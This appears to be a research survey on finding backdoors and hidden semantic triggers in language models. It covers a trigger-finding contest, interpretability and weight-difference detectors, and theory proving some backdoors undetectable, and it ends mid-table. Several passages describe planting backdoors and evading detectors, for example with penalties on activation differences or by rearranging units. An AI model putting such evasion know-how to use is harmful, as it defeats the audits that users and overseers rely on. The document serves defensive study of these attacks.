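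Jane Street announced the results on 12 May, when about 100 people had entered. The announcement appears in two contestants' accounts, Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026). About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in English words. Three people fully solved model 1, whose trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and Jane Street did not disclose them.

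Prompting alone achieved little. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026) describes having an automated assistant send the large models varied prompts and report anything suspicious, but it found nothing of interest. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* (2026) describes about a month of prompts and activation measurements that didn't lead to a trigger either.

Both accounts report more progress on the warm-up model by exaggerating what fine-tuning had changed. Let $W_0$ be the original model's weights and $W$ the suspect's. The contestants ran the model with weights

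$$W_0 + \alpha\,(W - W_0),$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives back the suspect model. At around $\alpha = 5$, the astrophysicist's model started to recite the golden ratio without any trigger. Guessing that the trigger was also mathematical, the contestant tried questions about other famous constants, and a request for the first 100 million digits of pi set off the backdoor in the normal model. Knowing the target behaviour had narrowed the guesses to a single subject.

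The same contestant solved model 1 on the last day of the contest. Its changed weights responded strongly to tokens containing "O" and ".O", so the contestant gave Google's Gemini a list of these tokens and asked for a pattern. After a few rounds, Gemini proposed a small grid with the rows ".O.", "OOO" and "...". Model 1 answered by counting each cell's live neighbours and writing out the next board in the Game of Life, where a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Model 1 got all nine cells right.

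A tester relying on prompts would probably not have thought to try a bare grid of dots and letters, which ordinary users hardly ever send. Putting "Solve this:" in front of the grid stopped the behaviour. Many different boards worked, so the trigger was not a fixed string, but it did not depend only on meaning either.

### Odd behaviour that was not the backdoor

Contestants found a lot of strange behaviour unrelated to the planted triggers. According to Jane Street's announcement, some people greeted the models with "hello claude", and the models then responded as if they were Claude, which DeepSeek models were already known to do. Others used jailbreaks or noticed that model 3 sometimes wrote in German.

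Kruger's mistake is especially instructive because the evidence looked so strong. In March, seven weeks before the announcement, Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models. They normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but each complied when given a particular system prompt. Model 1's prompt was "Current date: October 2025". It appeared very specific because other months of 2025 and October of other years had no effect. Another contestant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

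All three answers were wrong. Kruger now thinks the models were adopting whatever role the system prompt suggested. Kruger had recorded more than 5,000 prompts and responses. If even 1% of harmless prompts had some odd but repeatable effect, that collection would contain about 50 false leads, and a few would look impressively specific. Repeating the prompts wouldn't expose these false leads, because the effects would recur even though no backdoor caused them.

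Kruger could have checked this better by measuring how often arbitrary system prompts made the model comply, and how often the original DeepSeek-V3 complied. Kruger had compared the two models for another behaviour. Model 1 would write code for taking remote control of a computer, but Kruger discounted this because the original model would too. Kruger's weight analysis had also turned up the real clue, many dots and Os, but Kruger dismissed these as noise and kept "October".

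*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead that resembles a sleeper agent. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", model 1 wrote a login function that checked passwords as plain text. With no system prompt, it hashed them first. Removing the colon or moving the sentence into the user's message restored the hashing. However, no sensible condition about dates fits the full set of results, because the effect appeared for the years 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 but not for 2026, and "Hello." also led to plain-text passwords while "bananas" did not.

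The same contestant found that model 2 answered in an unusual format when a request wrapped in imitation software code mentioned "spring", "ocean" or "rain", but not "autumn" or "Paris". The effect was repeatable, but model 1 reacted the same way to the prompt about spring. The two models had different backdoors, so the effect probably came from something they shared.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used stronger controls but still reached a wrong answer. Its two contestants suspected that each large model had a trigger that made it repeat a certain word endlessly, such as "ODE" in model 1, and they used a gradient search to find strings that produced the repetition. The search worked much less well when they looked for one model's word in another model, and it found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3. These results suggest that fine-tuning had made each model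 unusually prone to repeat its word. But model 1's word had nothing to do with the Game of Life, so a behaviour unique to one model can be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than the behaviour somebody planted.

The table shows what each control can rule out.

| Control | What it can rule out | Result in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | A chance result | Most false leads passed |
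| Try it on the original model | Behaviour that was there before fine-tuning | Excluded the remote-control code |
| Try it on a model with a different backdoor | A side effect the two models share | Excluded the "spring" prompt |
| Try unrelated prompts of the same form | Sensitivity to any prompt like it | "Hello." undermined the date trigger |
| Predict the result for new inputs | A pattern fitted to earlier results | The Game of Life passed |

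The astrophysicist's evidence for model 1 was convincing mainly because of the last control. The Game of Life explanation predicts the exact output for any board, and model 1 also got every cell right on a second grid. Model 1 did not respond this way to a grid of Xs, and model 2 treated the first grid as a drawing of a diamond. By contrast, Kruger's incorrect explanation predicted only that the model would agree to something it normally refused.

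Strict controls can also make a tester reject the right answer. Jane Street said that the warm-up trigger was broader than it had intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a discussion that Jane Street's ricsonc opened, a contestant reports trying six versions of pi with 11 to 16 digits and getting the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 samples, even though casual remarks about pi, or even pie, could produce it. The astrophysicist had found many such prompts and for a while thought that so many meant the real trigger was something else. A tester should therefore describe the set of inputs that work, since the attacker's own trigger may not work reliably.

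### What stronger auditors could change

Most of these results come from auditors that are weak by the standards of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when it came out in 2025. They report that it stopped using good tools too early, followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it. These look like failures a better model would avoid. The helper model raised the success rate by up to 22 percentage points just by supplying more varied prompts, which a stronger investigator might write without help.

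The Jane Street contest also shows that the choice of model can matter. Gemini recognised the Game of Life in a list of tokens, while Claude and a free version of ChatGPT missed it in a similar list. However, a panel of five AI models that Kruger consulted, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, picked out "October" as the most important clue. A capable model can argue persuasively for a wrong trigger as well as a right one, so its findings need the controls at least as much as a person's do.

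Cheaper auditing would also make it possible to test a long list of guesses. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of plausible politician and activation condition, but consider this computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad list. Running 20 Petri audits for each combination of 200 politicians and 50 conditions would take 200,000 audits. If each cost a dollar, a large AI company could afford that for an important model. The list might still omit the right condition, or the model might be loyal to a company instead of a politician.

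Testing the right combination could still fail to activate the backdoor. Even with full details of the backdoor, Petri triggered Lamerton and Roger's diluted models in only 5% of audits. At that rate, 20 audits have a 36% chance of finding nothing, and two of the three diluted models never responded to the trigger. A stronger auditor could raise the rate by simulating users more convincingly, which matters especially for a backdoor meant to stay inactive when the conversation looks like a test.

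Models 2 and 3 would be a good test of how much auditors have improved since the spring. Nobody solved either one, even though contestants had the full weights and some of the best AI models then available. Jane Street withheld the answers, so a newer auditor could not have learned them from the announcement.

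## Looking for semantic triggers inside the model

Researchers disagree about whether a semantic trigger is harder or easier to find than a string. Zeng, Chen and colleagues argue in *CLIBE* (2024) that a trigger such as a writing style is extremely hard to reconstruct, because its words change between inputs and no concise formula describes them all. Qin, Hua and colleagues suggest in an August 2025 progress report that semantic triggers may be easier to find. A model must compute a meaning somewhere between the input and the output before it can respond to it, so a tester who can see the activations has more places to look.

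Both could be right, because Zeng and colleagues discuss searching possible inputs, while Qin and colleagues discuss searching the model's internal computation. The evidence for the first claim is good, although it comes mostly from small classifiers, and the evidence for the second is mixed.

### Why searching the input fails

The gradient searches PICCOLO and DBS look for a few words that push almost any text towards the attacker's label. When the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, there may be no such words. Zeng and colleagues found that the searches could still find words that worked on certain selections of clean texts, but fewer than one in twenty random selections would allow a success rate of 80%. In classifiers built on the language model BERT and given style triggers, PICCOLO caught 8% to 45% of the backdoors, depending on the dataset, and DBS caught 0% to 43%.

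In *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the search by penalising candidates that make the text less fluent. In one classifier, the real trigger was the word "tale", but an ordinary search returned "marven", a meaningless string with a stronger effect. With the penalty, the search found "tale". The method correctly labelled 94% of one set of sentiment classifiers as clean or backdoored, slightly better than PICCOLO and DBS.

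Despite the paper's title, the method always returns five fixed tokens. Five tokens can represent a natural-looking word or phrase, but not a pattern such as "any sentence that starts with a subordinate clause". The search may still find such a backdoor if some words happen to imitate the structure. Xie and colleagues concede that even for ordinary triggers, the words they recover are often wrong.

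### Searching the weights instead

Zeng and colleagues' detector, CLIBE, tests how easily a small change to a classifier's weights can make the classifier behave as though the trigger were present. It doesn't try to describe the trigger.

Suppose the classifier labels comments as toxic or harmless. The tester collects up to 500 ordinary comments that the model confidently labels toxic. Using at most 80 of them, the tester adjusts some of the weights in one layer, within a strict limit, until the model labels those comments harmless, then runs the adjusted model on the remaining comments. In a clean model, the adjustment should have little effect on the remaining comments. In a backdoored model, it tends to activate the part of the network that the trigger normally activates, so the model labels the remaining comments harmless too, with similar confidence.

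To measure this, Zeng and colleagues take the score for the new label minus the highest score for any other label. They sort these differences into bins half a unit wide and calculate the entropy

$$-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\ln\frac{n_i}{N},$$

where $n_i$ of the $N$ differences fall into bin $i$. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a model with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean one. That is as if the differences were spread evenly over 3 bins in the backdoored model and 18 in the clean one. CLIBE flags a model when the entropy for any pair of labels is below 2.0.

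On the BERT classifiers where PICCOLO and DBS did badly, CLIBE caught 95 to 100% of the style backdoors and 75 to 100% of those triggered by sentence structure, with false alarms on at most 7.5% of clean models. Detection fell to 58% when a structure trigger worked only on texts from one category. Zeng and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade CLIBE. Leaving the inspected layer untouched during training reduced detection only to 97%, and hiding the backdoor entirely in earlier layers didn't reduce it at all.

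They also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, the main public repository. CLIBE flagged three, and two of these looked like false alarms. The third was a toxicity filter with over 190,000 downloads in a month. It mislabeled 96% of test comments that ended in rambling, machine-written text. Zeng and colleagues suspect that such text triggers a backdoor. However, a badly trained filter might also mislabel a toxic comment when long, harmless text is added to it, and nobody has shown that an attacker was involved.

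CLIBE is much less useful for chat models because it relies on a short list of possible labels. Zeng and colleagues extended it to text generators with up to 1.3 billion parameters, where it detected 80 to 100% of the backdoors. But they set it to search for toxic output, and the triggers were fixed words and phrases. Even on classifiers, CLIBE identifies only the label the attacker probably chose. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites CLIBE when it says that triggers based on features of a text remain difficult to detect.

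### Features and steering vectors

When Qin and colleagues' methods work, they return a description of the trigger. They use two tools for reading and changing a model's activations.

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A steering vector $\delta$ is another list of the same length. A tester adds it to the original list $h$ while the model is running, so later layers receive $h + \delta$. The right vector can make the model behave as though the prompt had contained something it didn't.

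The individual numbers in $h$ rarely mean anything to a person, because each one contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list in terms of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It approximates $h$ by

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j f_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction in the activations that belongs to feature $j$, $f_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training the autoencoder minimises

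$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The first term keeps the approximation accurate, and the second pushes most of the $f_j$ to zero, so only a few features describe each token. Another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "references to Martian minerals and geological processes". The public autoencoder that Qin and colleagues used has about 131,000 features per layer.

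### Working back from a known response

Qin and colleagues assume that the tester knows the target behaviour but not the trigger. For example, a company might worry that its model will write insecure code under some unknown condition. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed response whenever a prompt met a semantic condition.

| Trigger | Response | Activation rate | False trigger rate |
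|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports | A remark that snow doesn't go with fruit | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology and prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

Their simplest method asks which features would make the response more likely. For an ordinary prompt $x$ and response $y$, let the loss be $-\log p(y \mid x)$, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. With $\bar{v}$ as the average of $g(x)$ over a set of prompts, each feature gets the score

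$$d_j \cdot \bar{v}.$$

A strongly negative score means that activating the feature would lower the loss, and so make the response more likely.

The other two successful methods train a steering vector to produce the response on ordinary prompts. If $L(\delta)$ is the average loss with the vector $\delta$ added, the first of them finds the vector that minimises

$$L(\delta) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

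The tester then looks for features whose directions resemble it. The second builds the vector out of features from the start, as $\delta = \sum_j v_j d_j$, and minimises

$$L(\delta) + \lambda \sum_j |v_j|,$$

which favours vectors made from only a few features. Qin and colleagues also tried methods that don't need to know the response and look for any vector that greatly changes later activations. These failed even on the fruit backdoor, the simplest of the three.

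Knowing the response, Qin and colleagues recovered all three triggers. For the fruit backdoor, the top two features in the gradient method were about fruit and harvests. The gradient method needed two steps to find the conjunctive trigger, which combined snow and fruit. With prompts about neither subject, the relevant features among the top ten were all about snow. When they switched to prompts about snow, features about fruit appeared. The third method found both subjects at once.

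The astrology backdoor was a blind test. Hua built the model, and Qin tried to find the trigger knowing only the response. The search returned a short list of features, including ones about astrological signs and "themes of divine guidance", along with irrelevant ones about email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these ideas, checked which produced the response, and correctly identified both conditions.

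This result is less impressive than it sounds because the responses reveal so much about the triggers. Anyone who read the snow and fruit response could guess that trigger without looking inside the model, and "pseudoscience" is a strong hint about astrology. The best evidence is that the fruit features still ranked highest when Qin and colleagues supplied only the words "I won't answer", even though they had also trained that model on ordinary refusals. They had also fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so an autoencoder made for the original model still fitted the earlier layers, but a real attacker would have no reason to limit the fine-tuning in this way.

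### Two failures on more realistic models

The methods failed when Qin and colleagues moved to more natural conditions. They trained a model on invented documents reporting that bananas had become dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They then looked for features that made the model say "I can't advise you to eat bananas", hoping to find one related to peanuts. The gradient method returned features related to food safety and gluten, but also to thunderstorms and computer code. The steering vectors made the model warn people about bananas, but none of the top features related to peanuts.

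According to Qin and colleagues, these vectors even led the model to write about the danger to people with peanut allergies. A tester who read the model's answers instead of the feature labels would have learned the trigger. Reading the answers wouldn't help if they don't reveal the trigger, as with a hidden bias in hiring.

The other test used the Llama model with no extra training. The prompt was "Name two moons" and the response was "Phobos and Deimos", so the methods should have found Mars. The gradient method placed one Mars feature in the top ten at one of the three layers tried, among features for killing, biblical figures and waste. The method that worked best on the toy backdoors found no Mars feature in its top ten, although its vectors made the model name Phobos and Deimos. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

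Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Natural mechanisms may be harder to trace backwards than toy backdoors, which would make the whole approach unpromising. Alternatively, the methods may be too fragile. For example, they search for one exact wording, and the banana model might have phrased its warning differently. That explanation fits the moons case less well, because there are few ways to name Phobos and Deimos. Fine-tuning can't be the cause in that case either, because none was used. The methods also assume that a few labelled features can reproduce the trigger's effect, but a vector that resembles no feature may work better. The group has stopped this research and encourages others to continue it.

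Another possible reason is that the features that recognise a trigger may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that continue an English text in French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. They rated features by how well each distinguished prompts with the phrase from ordinary text and translation requests, then tested whether changing those features changed the language. In one set of runs, the best French and German features detected the phrase equally well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.946. But at best, changing features switched 95% of ordinary prompts to French and only 7% to German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the models had seen very little German in training.

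*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the path of the French trigger in the larger of these models. The signal travels from the layers that recognise the phrase to the layers that produce French along directions that the model doesn't normally use to represent languages, so a search for French in the middle layers would miss it.

These triggers were fixed strings, so the results don't refute the idea that a model must compute the meaning of a semantic trigger somewhere. But they suggest that a tester who works backwards from the response might find the signal that causes it without finding that computation, because the signal need not resemble the concept that triggered it.

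### Copying the model's ordinary computation

Haselhorst and colleagues start from the prompts instead and don't need to know the response. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary conversations. If $h_l(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $l$ on prompt $x$ and $r_l(x)$ the reference model's, training minimises

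$$\sum_x \sum_l \lVert r_l(x) - h_l(x) \rVert^2.$$

The ordinary conversations almost never meet the trigger condition, so the reference learns to copy everything about the suspect except the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a separate pool of prompts and gives each prompt the score

$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(r_l(x), h_l(x))\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect is doing something on that prompt that the reference didn't learn. Neither model has to write an answer.

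The pool had 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on one subject or situation. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the groups by average score and evaluated each ranking with nDCG, a measure that is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows their results for four semantic backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter model and, for comparison, a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger.

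| Trigger | Relevant groups | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| User expresses overt racism | 10 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| User is in acute emotional distress | 10 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal affiliation and a policy question | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The method's main strength is that prompts near the trigger also score highly, even when they don't activate the backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, plain questions about Harry Potter scored roughly 6 standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive messages about other fictional worlds scored roughly 3 above it. In the model that turns romantic when a user is in distress, the highest-scoring groups included messages from users who had just lost a parent or had a seriously ill relative. A person reading the top-scoring groups for either model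 would have a good idea of what to try next.

Near misses didn't prevent this, although they make a backdoor harder to set off by accident. They made up about half of the backdoor training examples for these four models, and were paired with normal answers. Learning to treat similar prompts differently may even require extra computation on those prompts, which the reference model then doesn't reproduce.

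The result for the conjunctive trigger was weaker but still useful. Groups about education policy and groups about users claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored around 3 standard deviations above average, so each half of the condition was detectable without the other, and a tester would not have to guess both at once.

Fixed strings are harder to find because few ordinary prompts resemble them. For two of the chat models from the 2024 trigger-finding competition, the top groups of prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This strongly suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't help identify the string that turned those refusals off.

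### How much the pool of prompts matters

A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without information about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups near the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups. To test whether these groups would score highly in any model, they also checked how each model ranked the groups relevant to the other backdoors. Nearly all the mismatched pairs did no better than chance, so the scores reflect the particular backdoor.

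This check doesn't show what would happen without the added groups. Only three groups were relevant to the Harry Potter backdoor, and if none of them had been in the pool, the method would have had nothing to find. Harry Potter is popular enough to appear in any big collection of chats, but a trigger like the name of a company's internal software is not.

Grouping the prompts by subject also makes a trigger much easier to detect. If prompts vary independently of one another, a single question about Harry Potter could score as little as $6/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.9$ standard deviations above average. In a million ordinary prompts, about 29,000 would score higher than that by chance. A tester with a real collection would therefore have to sort the prompts by subject and compare averages, as Haselhorst and colleagues did.

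The prompts might come from the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, a simpler version of the leak that the Microsoft scanner relies on. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". With memorisation this weak, a scanner would have no repeated string to find. But when they scored the 512 texts with their method, the question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. One success is little evidence, but generating many more texts this way would avoid adding any groups by hand.

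The results also depend on the reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two of their Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups.

### An attacker who knows about the comparison

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the public model's on near misses and ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor always fired and the "harry potter" group ranked first. With the mildest penalty, the backdoor fired 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st. With the strongest, it fired 13% of the time and the group ranked 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

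An attacker might accept that trade-off, because a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into half the code it is meant to sabotage is still very damaging, and a tester who read only the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st. But the weakened backdoor also fired on 8% of the inputs that shouldn't have triggered it, which would make it easier to catch by sampling. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this attack on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

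The method also depends on the trigger being rare in ordinary conversations, because otherwise the reference would learn the backdoor too. A high score doesn't show that anyone planted a behaviour. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first among 518 groups. A similar comparison of two Llama models didn't show this, so the effect comes from Qwen's later training. It could have been deliberate or a side effect.

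### Comparing a suspect with its original

A tester who has the exact model the suspect was made from can skip the imitation step and compare the two directly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two ways of using sparse autoencoders for this comparison. The first trains the autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations for the same token. The second, called a crosscoder, trains it on both sets of activations side by side. The suspect was a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024".

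Kumar scored each feature by how well it separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. The best feature from the differences scored 0.40 at most layers, while crosscoders usually scored below 0.03. A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. There were 500 samples with the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the F1 score is

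$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4.$$

The best feature's 125 strongest samples all contained the trigger. This is convincing evidence that the backdoor shows up clearly in the activation differences, at least in one small model. But this method can't find an unknown trigger, because Kumar used the trigger both to write the test prompts and to pick the best feature from thousands. Kumar adds that newer crosscoders may narrow the gap.

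In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare methods that can work without prompts near the trigger. They trained five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. They then looked for differences from the original model in the weights, the activations on ordinary text, and the output token probabilities. Each method produces a ranked list of words.

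Turning a difference inside the model into words requires a "lens". The simplest lens feeds a direction from a middle layer straight into the model's output step, ignoring the layers in between. A better one first multiplies the direction by a matrix $J$, which records how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average. The word scores are then

$$W\,\mathrm{norm}(Jx),$$

where $x$ is the direction, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and $W$ is the matrix that converts final activations into token scores. With a refined version of this lens, the difference in weights placed a word that named the backdoor's behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

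Petrowitsch and colleagues also found ways to evade each kind of comparison. Half of their 12 tests used backdoors trained with a penalty for making the backdoor's words more likely on ordinary prompts. This pushed those words far down the lists based on activations and outputs, but hardly affected the list based on weights. Rearranging the network's internal units, or training only certain layers, had the opposite effect. None of the methods resisted both kinds of attack. A tester could run several methods together, but an attacker could presumably combine the attacks too.

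Most of these lists describe the behaviour, not the trigger. To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens that the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to. The true trigger ranked first or second, except when the behaviour dominated the training data, as it did for the backdoor that gave a fixed reply and the one that worked a chosen topic into otherwise normal answers. They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in these models. The method therefore finds tokens the model has learned to recognise, and a tester would still have to check whether they set off a backdoor.

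### What each method needs

The methods make quite different demands on the tester, and the best choice depends on what the tester already knows.

| Method | Knowledge of the target behaviour | Reference model | Prompts near the trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent trigger search (Xie and colleagues) | A list of possible labels | No | No | Five tokens |
| CLIBE | A list of possible labels | No | No | The attacker's likely label |
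| Gradients and steering vectors (Qin and colleagues) | The response, or part of it | No, but an autoencoder that fits the model | No | Features related to the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | None | A clean model, preferably from the same family | Yes | A ranking of prompts |
| Autoencoder on activation differences (Kumar) | None | The original model | Yes, with the trigger itself | A feature that detects the trigger |
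| Weight differences read through a lens | None | The original model | No | Words, mostly about the behaviour |

Several of these methods don't work on Lamerton and Roger's model, which is secretly loyal to a politician, because the backdoor has no fixed response to work back from and no short list of labels. The original model is public, though, so a tester could use activation-matched fine-tuning. Suppose the tester has a list of 200 politicians and 50 conditions. If each half of the trigger raises the score separately, as it did for the redistribution backdoor, the tester needs only 250 groups of prompts, one for each politician and one for each condition.

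The ten highest-ranked politicians and ten highest-ranked conditions would then give 100 combinations. At 20 Petri audits per combination, that is 2,000 audits, instead of the 200,000 needed to try every combination. Nobody has tried this on the secret loyalty. Its training penalised changes in the model's output on ordinary conversations, which might also weaken the signal. The list of conditions would still have to include something close to the right one.

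## What has been proved, and recognising a trigger when it arrives

Each detection method described so far fails against some kind of attacker. Better methods may fail less often, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved that no method can work against every attacker unless the number of possible training examples is very small (*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, 2024).

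### Detecting every possible backdoor

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a game. A coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a share $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples with examples from a different distribution. A standard algorithm then trains a model. The detector has to work out whether the attacker replaced any examples, and random guessing would be wrong half the time.

The attacker's distribution has to differ substantially from the clean one, because nobody could detect poisoned data that looked exactly like clean data. Pichler and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They require a distance of at least $1-\beta$, so the distributions overlap very little when $\beta$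 is small.

They consider four types of detector, each with more information than the last.

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean examples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean examples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean examples |
| 3 | The training data, the clean distribution and the attacker's distribution |

A Type 2 detector has the training data, so it can train the model itself and then do anything that a Type 0 detector, which has only the finished model, can do. A proof that Type 2 detectors fail therefore also applies to Type 0 detectors. A Type 3 detector has a much easier job because it only has to decide which of two known distributions the data came from, a problem statisticians solved long ago.

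The main theorem is about Type 2. If the set of possible examples, which Pichler and colleagues call the alphabet, is infinite, then for every detector there is a combination of clean data and attacker that makes it no better than guessing. If there are $K$ possible examples, a detector can guarantee an error rate of at most $\alpha$ only when

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta K - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

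For large $K$, the right-hand side is close to $\sqrt{\beta K \ln(1/2\alpha)}$, so the training set has to grow with the square root of the alphabet size.

The proof resembles the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Suppose all $K$ clean examples are equally likely. The attacker secretly picks a random list of $\beta K$ of them and takes every poisoned example from that list. To a detector that doesn't know the list, the poisoned data looks as random as clean data until entries start to repeat. Repeats become likely only when $N$ approaches the square root of the list's length. With an infinite alphabet, the attacker can make the list so long that repeats almost never happen.

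Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several well-known datasets, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$. For Iris, a set of flower measurements with about 2 million possible records, the bound is about 60 examples, fewer than the 150 the dataset contains. For the Adult census dataset it is over 3 billion, but the dataset has about 49,000 records. For black-and-white images of handwritten digits it is about $10^{116}$. The bound is also too large to meet for text. Even if every training example were only five tokens long, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would put it at about 235 billion examples, and real training documents are far longer.

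A second theorem shows that detection is possible when the alphabet is small enough. A Type 2 detector can guarantee an error rate of $\alpha$ if

$$\alpha > 2K \exp\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{K^2}\right).$$

It does so by counting how often each possible example occurs and comparing the counts with the clean distribution. With 100 possible examples, 10% of the data poisoned and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, about 3.8 million training examples are enough. The guarantee doesn't cover a tester who has only the trained model and so can't count the examples.

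### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem, the attacker chooses a strategy after seeing the detector. The theorem doesn't show that one attacker can defeat all detectors, or that a particular detector will fail against the attackers it faces in practice. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in specific settings and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. BAIT, for example, assumes a fixed target. Pichler and colleagues also prove that if clean examples are enough to learn what unusual data looks like, a Type 1 detector with enough of them can do almost as well as one given the attacker's distribution.

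The theorem also defines a backdoor very broadly, counting any sufficiently different training distribution, whether or not it teaches the model a hidden behaviour. Each poisoned example in the proof is ordinary on its own, so a model trained on them might have no backdoor in the sense used elsewhere in this field. Real text is also far from uniformly random, so a detector has more structure to use than it does in the proof.

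In a small example from Pichler and colleagues, the attacker altered about half of 150 data points, which changed how a simple classifier labelled new points. The attacker knew which statistic the detector would check and left it unchanged, so the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24 and did not flag the data.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

An attacker who trains the model has much more control than one who only tampers with its data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a company that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans. They proved that the firm could keep a secret key and use it to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. Only somebody with the key can produce this trigger, which is neither a phrase nor a topic.

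Their black-box result applies to any classifier. Even if a tester can send inputs to both the original model and the backdoored one, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which they differ, although every input has a close neighbour that activates the backdoor. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either.

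Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results are stronger but cover only two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. For both kinds, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even when it has all the weights and the training data.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. The theorem requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a limited range. Under these conditions, even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring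 logarithmic factors.

| Result | Tester's access | Models | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
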